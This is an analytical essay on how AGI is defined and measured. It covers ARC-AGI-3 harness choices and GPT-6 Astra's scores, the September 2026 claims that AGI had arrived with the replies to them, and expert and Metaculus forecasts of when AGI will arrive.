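ARC Prize's standard harness shows the model the screen, takes its move and shows it the result. A reasoning model thinks privately before it replies, and the harness discards that thinking after every move. The model can still read its earlier replies, so it has to include in each reply any reasoning it will need later. In the version that OpenAI examined, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens.

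OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One gives the model its earlier private reasoning back on each new move. The other, called compaction, summarises a record that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote only a sixth as much. (Its 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 on the semi-private ones also suggest that the public games are easier.)

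ARC Prize has since added a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses whatever memory features the model's developer has designed. In September it tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on both. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the standard run.

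Each of these scores is the highest of six, one for each reasoning setting. On the adapter the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning turned off. On the standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2) than with a little (17.5). This may be because, with reasoning turned off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

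Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra raised the two scores in November, to 70.3 per cent on the standard harness and 100 per cent on the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar gap, with 49.8 per cent on the standard harness and 97.5 on the adapter. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, while Zvi Mowshowitz gave its score as 79 per cent in November. Both figures are well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3, so the choice of harness affects which company appears to lead.

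### Which harness is fair

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, fairly objects that the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role, because the new model made more difference than the harness did. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 for Astra. With OpenAI's memory settings, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, and that was on the public games.

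ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so models from different companies can be compared. It also believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The adapter, by contrast, carries reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, and each developer's version may work differently.

There is also good reason to distrust harnesses in general, because they may contain their designers' intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but with the same harness the model still scored zero on another game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the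 game and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 per cent on the public games. The researchers designed the method for games of this kind, and it gives the model a procedure for learning one. ARC Prize excludes public games from its official scores. To show why, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

The adapter is different because nobody built it for these games. Chollet made this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make the comparison less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. The adapter also worked on hidden games,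 where a harness tailored to the public ones would probably fail.

The human players had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Taking that ability away from a model makes it less comparable to a person, particularly when its developers trained it to rely on earlier reasoning. The adapter is therefore better for comparing a model with people, although the standard harness is better for ranking companies' models under equal conditions. Because the skill-acquisition definition uses people as its standard, the adapter score is more relevant to whether Astra meets it.

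### How Astra played

On the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game with parts that stretch and turn, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 were the colours of the parts. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position on the grid, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Astra's notes are better evidence of learning than the score alone, because they show the model recording rules and plans for the particular game it was playing.

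In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs using a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols. It checked its predictions against what it saw. Human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

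With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it could finish a game. Brute-force search programs still do, but ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

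Some of Astra's advantage may come from the fact that the measure doesn't count thinking between moves, so a model can reason at length to avoid a wasted move. People had about 20 minutes for each game and earned $5 for finishing it, with no reward for saving moves, so it made sense for them to press a few keys to see what happened. They might have set a tougher baseline if they had been offered a bonus for using fewer moves.

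### Experience inside the game and before it

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Before the launch, Chollet and colleagues presented the number of moves as a measure of learning efficiency, and Astra has passed the human standard on that measure. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the move count now after treating it as a measure of learning while AI was losing.

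Still, the move count covers only part of what the skill-acquisition definition requires. Chollet's 2019 formula divides by a system's prior knowledge as well as its experience, but the move count includes only experience gained inside the game. The score does not adjust for how much Astra's training prepared it for the games. It also does not adjust for the human players' past, which may include years of video games, though no person has had anything like a language model's training.

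Practice on imitation games would be the most damaging kind of preparation. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such practice, but does not address in its post on Astra whether OpenAI trained the model this way. The practice is less useful than it was for the coloured-grid puzzles because the public and hidden games differ, but it still has some use because every game has the same type of screen and controls and draws on the same core knowledge.

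Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and Faisal reports that all the winning programs can run offline. The same team had won a small preview contest the year before with 12.58 per cent, using a network that learned which moves would change the screen. The 2026 competition uses a different hidden set from the one Astra faced, so the scores are not directly comparable. But since a program prepared for these games can reach 72 per cent, a score at that level does not prove general ability.

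The published results give no reason to discount Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, and the model also proves theorems and writes software. It is reasonable to conclude that Astra can learn a new game of this type in fewer moves than most people who manage to finish it. But 55 games that take a person a few minutes each are too narrow a test to show whether it could learn "any skill" as efficiently.

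The move count also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers between $13 and $18. The formula in the skill-acquisition definition leaves out cost too, so the expense does not count against Astra under that definition, though it would matter to an employer.

### Whether the goalposts moved

OpenAI presented Astra's score as a sign that the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, for two main reasons. The games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

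Critics can point out that AI has now mastered three ARC tests in turn, and that each time ARC Prize has responded with a harder test or plans for one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, held that there is no AGI until AI has mastered every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. That standard may never be met if there can always be another version.

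ARC Prize's publicity had encouraged people to expect more from the test. Semafor based its headline, "AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives", on what the organisation had said about ARC-AGI-3. In April ARC Prize wrote of its human results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could easily infer that closing the gap between AI and humans on the test would mean AGI had arrived.

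Passing an ARC-AGI test does not show that a system is an AGI, and ARC Prize had warned against that inference. It presented passing each test as necessary for AGI, but never as sufficient. This is consistent with Chollet's remark to Fast Company in 2026 that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI.

This defence requires that some result could be enough, and Chollet had already set that standard as the point where nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new test checks whether AI has met the standard, and does not change it. AI is getting closer to meeting it. AI took five years to master the first ARC test, about 18 months to master the second and six months to master the third. ARC Prize spent longer than six months making ARC-AGI-3, having released a preview eight months before the full launch.

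ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may be harder to reconcile with Chollet's line. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people seldom invent anything, and hardly anyone can improve an AI system. If untrained people can do the new tasks in a test centre, as they did the games, the old standard will still apply. If they cannot, an AI's failure would not show that it falls short of ordinary people, and ARC Prize would in effect have raised the standard from the general public to inventors.

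## The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he added "it might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

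### Two claims without a definition

Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

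He was also vague about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". On that view, AGI arrives when enough people think it has, and he did not say what they should look for. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

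Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. This financial interest is a reason to ask for Huang's evidence, though it does not make him wrong.

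Huang had also declared in March that AGI had arrived, and he defined it then as an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. His September post did not mention that definition, as Roytburg (2026) observes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra might in theory be able to build such a company, but that the idea was "a hypothetical" until somebody did it.

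When an interviewer asked Huang again later in September, he answered that AGI was here and gave the driverless car as an example, according to 龙's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*. He said he needed the car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it was already superintelligent within that narrow field. But Pennachin and Goertzel called skill in a single field "narrow AI", and they used "AGI" to mean its opposite.

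The Next Web reported that Brockman, at least, had used the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But the article describes that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is not the Charter's wording, and it quotes no definition from Brockman.

### Marcus and the AGI Society reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up a list of ten very different tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Marcus judged that Astra could do one or two.

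The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. The first two tasks suit that purpose, but hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. A low score therefore shows that Astra cannot do what the most gifted people do in several fields, but does not show how it compares with an ordinary graduate.

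A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game.

The comparison has large gaps. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had run some of the other tests on Astra. The coffee test needs a body, which Astra lacks.

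The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI could count both models towards its own definition of AGI, because the Charter uses the plural "systems", but Brockman and Huang were talking about a single system.

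Even for Astra alone, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported gains on most of its tests, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked it below Sol on a version of GDPval, the test of office work from 44 occupations. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers distrusted OpenAI's figures because several had changed around the launch, including the ARC-AGI-3 score, which went from 98.6 per cent in a draft to 99.9. ARC Prize measured both of those scores, one at Astra's highest reasoning setting and the other at a lower one, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better result.

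### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure a model against an ordinary educated person, and it predates Astra by almost a year. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus is one of its 33 authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned this into a score by borrowing from the study of human intelligence. For more than a century, psychologists have given people sets of tests and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts the results into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and narrower ones within them, such as induction. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and adapted tests made for people. They count a system that earns all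 100 points as an AGI.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned methods alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
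| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
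| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The equal weights reward breadth. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so even the proofs that AI found in 2026 could not have raised the score. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this because they want to describe the mind of one educated person. They exclude superhuman expertise and the know-how that makes a worker valuable, and they say the score does not predict how many jobs AI will automate.

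The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests measure whether a system can recall the gist of a story it was given earlier, repeat a short sequence after a delay, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. Much the same gap stopped Patel from using a model as his video editor.

Only two of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, directly concern what a system can do with something new. A system that had stored a great deal but could learn nothing might therefore earn as many as 80 points, but only the other 20 matter under the skill-acquisition definition. One of the tests for on-the-spot reasoning, inferring an unstated rule from feedback, closely resembles an ARC puzzle.

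### What an average can hide

Suppose one system gets full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage, while another gets 9 points out of 10 for all ten. Both total 90. The second system is a little worse than an educated adult at everything. The first matches an educated adult in nine abilities but forgets by the next day what its employer told it, so the two would perform very differently in most jobs.

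No formula that treats the ten abilities alike can distinguish a missing sense from an inability to remember anything new. Adding the scores gives 90 to the system that cannot store a memory, and also to a well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth and earns no points for auditory processing. Multiplying the scores would give both of them zero, which is absurd for the deaf adult. People can often work around a missing sense, but working around an inability to form new memories is much harder. Somebody therefore has to judge which abilities are essential to general intelligence.

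Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring all 100 points for AGI, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent does not mean that it was more than halfway to AGI, because the last missing ability might take longer to build than the other nine together. The threshold is also so strict that the deaf adult fails it, and so, probably, would many educated people who read slowly or have no ear for music.

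It is also unclear what counts as having a memory. Astra can write notes to itself and read them later. Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system learns from its user and adapts, whether it keeps its memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately because a system may use one ability to compensate for another in a general task.

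The *Continual-ARC* experiments suggest that both sides are partly right, since good notes helped systems with familiar kinds of puzzle but hardly at all with new ones. Notes may well help a system score points for recalling a story without making it better at learning.

### One model under five definitions

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, grades systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they cover, rather than giving a single yes or no. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. There are three higher levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the framework put the leading language models at "Emerging", and that "Competent" is the level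 that matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No | Astra completes about 21 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and 41.4 per cent of the office workflows in AutomationBench, and it does no physical work. |
| Skill-acquisition definition: learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people | For small games; not shown beyond them | Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and beat the human move count on 96 per cent of levels. The games take minutes, and the score ignores what Astra learned in training. |
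| *A Definition of AGI*: all 100 points across ten abilities | Almost certainly not | One gap is enough to fail. GPT-5 had no points for storing memories, and leading models still make simple visual mistakes. |
| *Levels of AGI*: the "Competent" level | Undecided | Astra far exceeds the median specialist in mathematics and falls well short in much design work. The framework has no fixed list of tasks to settle which counts for more. |
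| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No | Marcus counts one or two. Some of the tasks are beyond almost every adult. |

The first row is less secure than it looks from the 21 per cent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the Charter definition has two parts, breadth and autonomy, and Astra has clearly advanced on autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, while Sol completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes each. Astra would come much closer to the threshold if the list of jobs consisted mostly of forms, spreadsheets and legal drafts. It would still have to outperform people at most paid work, and no published result comes close to showing that.

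The first two rows also describe the same model, Astra, which is close to perfect at learning unfamiliar games but fails at about four in five freelance projects. Part of the contrast comes from the human standards, since ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra with a median player, while the Remote Labor Index compares it with finished work that had already satisfied a client. A more realistic standard would narrow the gap but seems unlikely to close it.

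The rest of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Everything a player needs to know in an ARC game appears on a small grid, the rules never change, and the game shows whether a move has worked. The freelance projects are much longer. Many end in a building or an animation that the worker must judge by eye, with no signal that a client will find it amateurish. A quick learner who had never studied architecture would fail such projects for lack of knowledge. Astra has read more about architecture than any architect, so its failures more likely come from checking visual work poorly and from errors that accumulate over a long job.

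The 21 per cent is hard to explain for anyone who expected fast learning to bring economic usefulness. Those who regard language models as stores of memorised methods have to explain how one learned 55 hidden games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI". He thought the word "general" probably meant that no single test could ever settle whether AGI had arrived.

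### The case that AGI is already here

All five definitions require a certain level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats performance and generality as separate. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In 2023 he and fellow AI researcher Peter Norvig declared in an essay that AGI had arrived, because the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of other tasks.

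He is right that a system can be general and bad at everything, as a beginner is. But if any open-ended ability is enough to count as AGI, the term already applied to the weak models of several years ago and doesn't capture what has changed since. It is also useless for the questions people usually have about AGI, such as whether it will take their jobs, because the answers depend on how capable the system is.

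A second version of the argument still requires human-level intelligence, but lowers the standard to the one people apply to one another. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made this case in *Nature* early in 2026. Nobody expects an intelligent person to be free of error or good at everything. Einstein, for example, could not speak Mandarin. They argued that the leading models of the time already qualified if judged as we would judge a stranger, by conversation and by the range of problems they could handle.

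In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this confuses good scores on particular, often well-known tasks with intelligence. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say once meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. They see economic definitions as another later weakening of the term.

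Their history is only half right. Voss and the editors of the first book on AGI did stress learning, but Gubrud was using the term in 1997 for machines that could take over human jobs, so the economic meaning is at least as old as the one based on learning. Their point about well-known tasks has also weakened since September, because no model could have known the hidden ARC games in advance. Their demand for reliability still holds. We can safely assume that a stranger who can discuss physics can also count coffee mugs in a photograph and remember our name tomorrow. We can't safely assume either of a language model, and this is the real weakness of judging it as we would a person.

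Two pioneers of AGI research who spoke to Musser also think that today's models fall short, for different reasons. Ben Goertzel had been working with Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a high standard for human-level ability, since most people could not do Goertzel's work. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness complained that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. His objection is close to Chollet's because it concerns how much data a system needs to learn, and it would stand however well Astra performed.

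### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers conclude that the term "AGI" does more harm than good when the same model can pass, fail or partly pass depending on the definition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general" is the wrong name for matching it. Goertzel and Pennachin conceded much the same about people when they introduced the term, and Chollet agrees that human generality has limits, but all three kept the term.

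*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the shared term gives researchers the illusion of a shared goal and lets them avoid saying what they want to build and for whom. It recommends that they name specific goals instead and accept that there will be several.

Events in September supported this advice. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, announced that the first stage of AGI was under way. It described this stage as a system that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is neither general nor autonomous. Readers learn more from being told that Astra masters small games faster than people and completes a fifth of freelance projects than from being told that AGI has or has not arrived.

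People have tied decisions to the term "AGI", and those decisions would remain if the term were dropped. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project, for example, depends on how close that project is to AGI. Anyone who wanted to enforce the promise without the term would have to specify a capability instead, which would serve as a definition of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore assesses which definitions are fit for such decisions. It groups them into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, economic substitution, a place on a scale of capabilities such as DeepMind's, a psychological profile, or efficiency in acquiring skill. A sixth position is not to measure AGI at all. The paper scores each position on five criteria, then examines whether the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated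 adult on many cognitive tasks holds under each.

The claim holds only under performance-based definitions. It fails under the scale, profile and skill-acquisition definitions, and it cannot be judged under the economic ones without evidence that AI has replaced workers. The paper also notes that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it takes "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition that covers ten abilities, but requires only "many cognitive tasks", a condition that a system can meet despite large gaps. One researcher did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best ARC score cited in the paper is 24 per cent, so Astra's results would at least make the skill-acquisition verdict closer.

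The paper also proposes examining not just the scores but who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it. These questions apply directly to Brockman and Huang, whose companies both stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the outside body whose test they could point to, declined to call Astra an AGI. The expert panel that might have ruled on such a declaration had lost its purpose in April, when OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause.

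## How the definition changes the forecast

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people, using two wordings of the question. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions excluded advantages that come from being human, such as being allowed on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

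*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116. The question about tasks drew 1,714 answers and the one about jobs 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

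Machines that can do every task can do every task in every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet it came out 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in a 2016 survey, in which researchers put the date for tasks at 2061 and full automation of labour 122 years away, in 2138.

### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers about tasks and jobs differ. The wording alone may explain it, or respondents may think a job is more than the tasks in it. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about jobs first had to consider a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop assistant and an AI researcher, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific occupations may make automation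 seem further off than thinking about "tasks".

In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned jobs, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. The second suggestion has some indirect support. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording excluded deployment. If professional analysts read the definition that way, some respondents probably did too.

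Smaller changes in the question also changed the answers. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked by what year machines would be that likely to do every task. They put an even chance 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and they put an even chance 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Because of such effects, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range for full automation, from 2048 to 2103, instead of a single year.

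The survey's respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but it did both in about three. They would presumably give earlier dates for the broad milestones today. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it released its *FAQ* on the method in October 2025.

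### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked members in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and that costs no more than five times as much as a person to run.

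The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, though news reports can easily present it as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Including that possibility, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. It passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s, judging by the experts' 75 per cent point of 2065.

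Other forecasters put a similar milestone 20 years earlier. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a median of 2030 among people who took part in its previous survey, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The difference can be explained by who responded, but not by the definition, which is at least as strict as the expert panel's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* characterises the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who already expected human-level AI by 2040. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people who share a definition and data still reach very different dates.

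Recent accuracy somewhat favours the earlier dates. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in that survey was mostly right about benchmarks related to AI research. The expert panel was too cautious on at least one measure, the "time horizon" tracked by the testing organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The panel expected the horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. However, accurate forecasts about software over a few months are limited evidence for forecasts about every office job over decades.

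### Metaculus and its lists of feats

Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, has tried to avoid arguments about meaning in two of its questions by listing feats that a single AI system must perform.

To count as "weakly general", a system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in the Winograd Schema Challenge. It must also beat three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American admissions exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. Finally, it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

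The stricter question replaces these with a two-hour Turing test. According to the version quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, judges may send images and audio as well as text and are told to try to expose the machine. The system must also answer expert questions across many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic equipment.

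Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median date of July 2032 for the stricter question in 2025, and the middle half of forecasts ran from late 2027 to the end of 2041. A copy of the page on Longterm Wiki shows a median of September 2032 in mid-March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. When the median for the stricter question was 2032, the median for the weaker one was about 2027, so changing the list of feats moved the forecast by about five years.

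By February 2026 AI had arguably done three of the four feats on the weaker list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left the Atari game. But those are three different models, and Metaculus requires one model to do all four. The limit on SAT papers is also a problem, because training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten, and developers do not disclose what it contains.

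The Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, comes closest to Chollet's definition because the system has to learn it within a fixed amount of playing time. Astra's results on the ARC games suggest that a current model could learn it, although Montezuma's Revenge keeps running while the player thinks. The game has also been famous since the 1980s, so any large model will have been trained on descriptions of its rooms.

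On the stricter list, current models almost certainly meet the requirements for expert questions and programming. The Turing test is harder to judge. Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests, so a judge can identify one by asking for something its terms of service forbid, and a company has little reason to build a model that would comply. The model car requires dexterity, so the 2032 date may be largely a forecast about robots, and readers who care only about intellectual work should expect AI to meet those requirements sooner.

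A system could also do everything on the stricter list without being a good learner. The creator of the Manifold betting market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might qualify. The market had only seven traders, who put the chance that the list is too weak at 76 per cent.

### Forecasting effects instead

Some forecasters avoid the term AGI and instead ask what AI will do to the world. "Transformative AI" is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a narrower target, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Neither term specifies how the AI works,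 how it learned or whether it is one system or thousands.

The same people can give earlier dates for AI's effects than for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24 per cent chance that it would rank level with agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank higher, a combined 35 per cent chance of something like transformative AI. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80 per cent). The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but many of the experts evidently think AI could remake society without first outperforming most professionals in every office job.

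The effects could also lag behind the capability. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty years.

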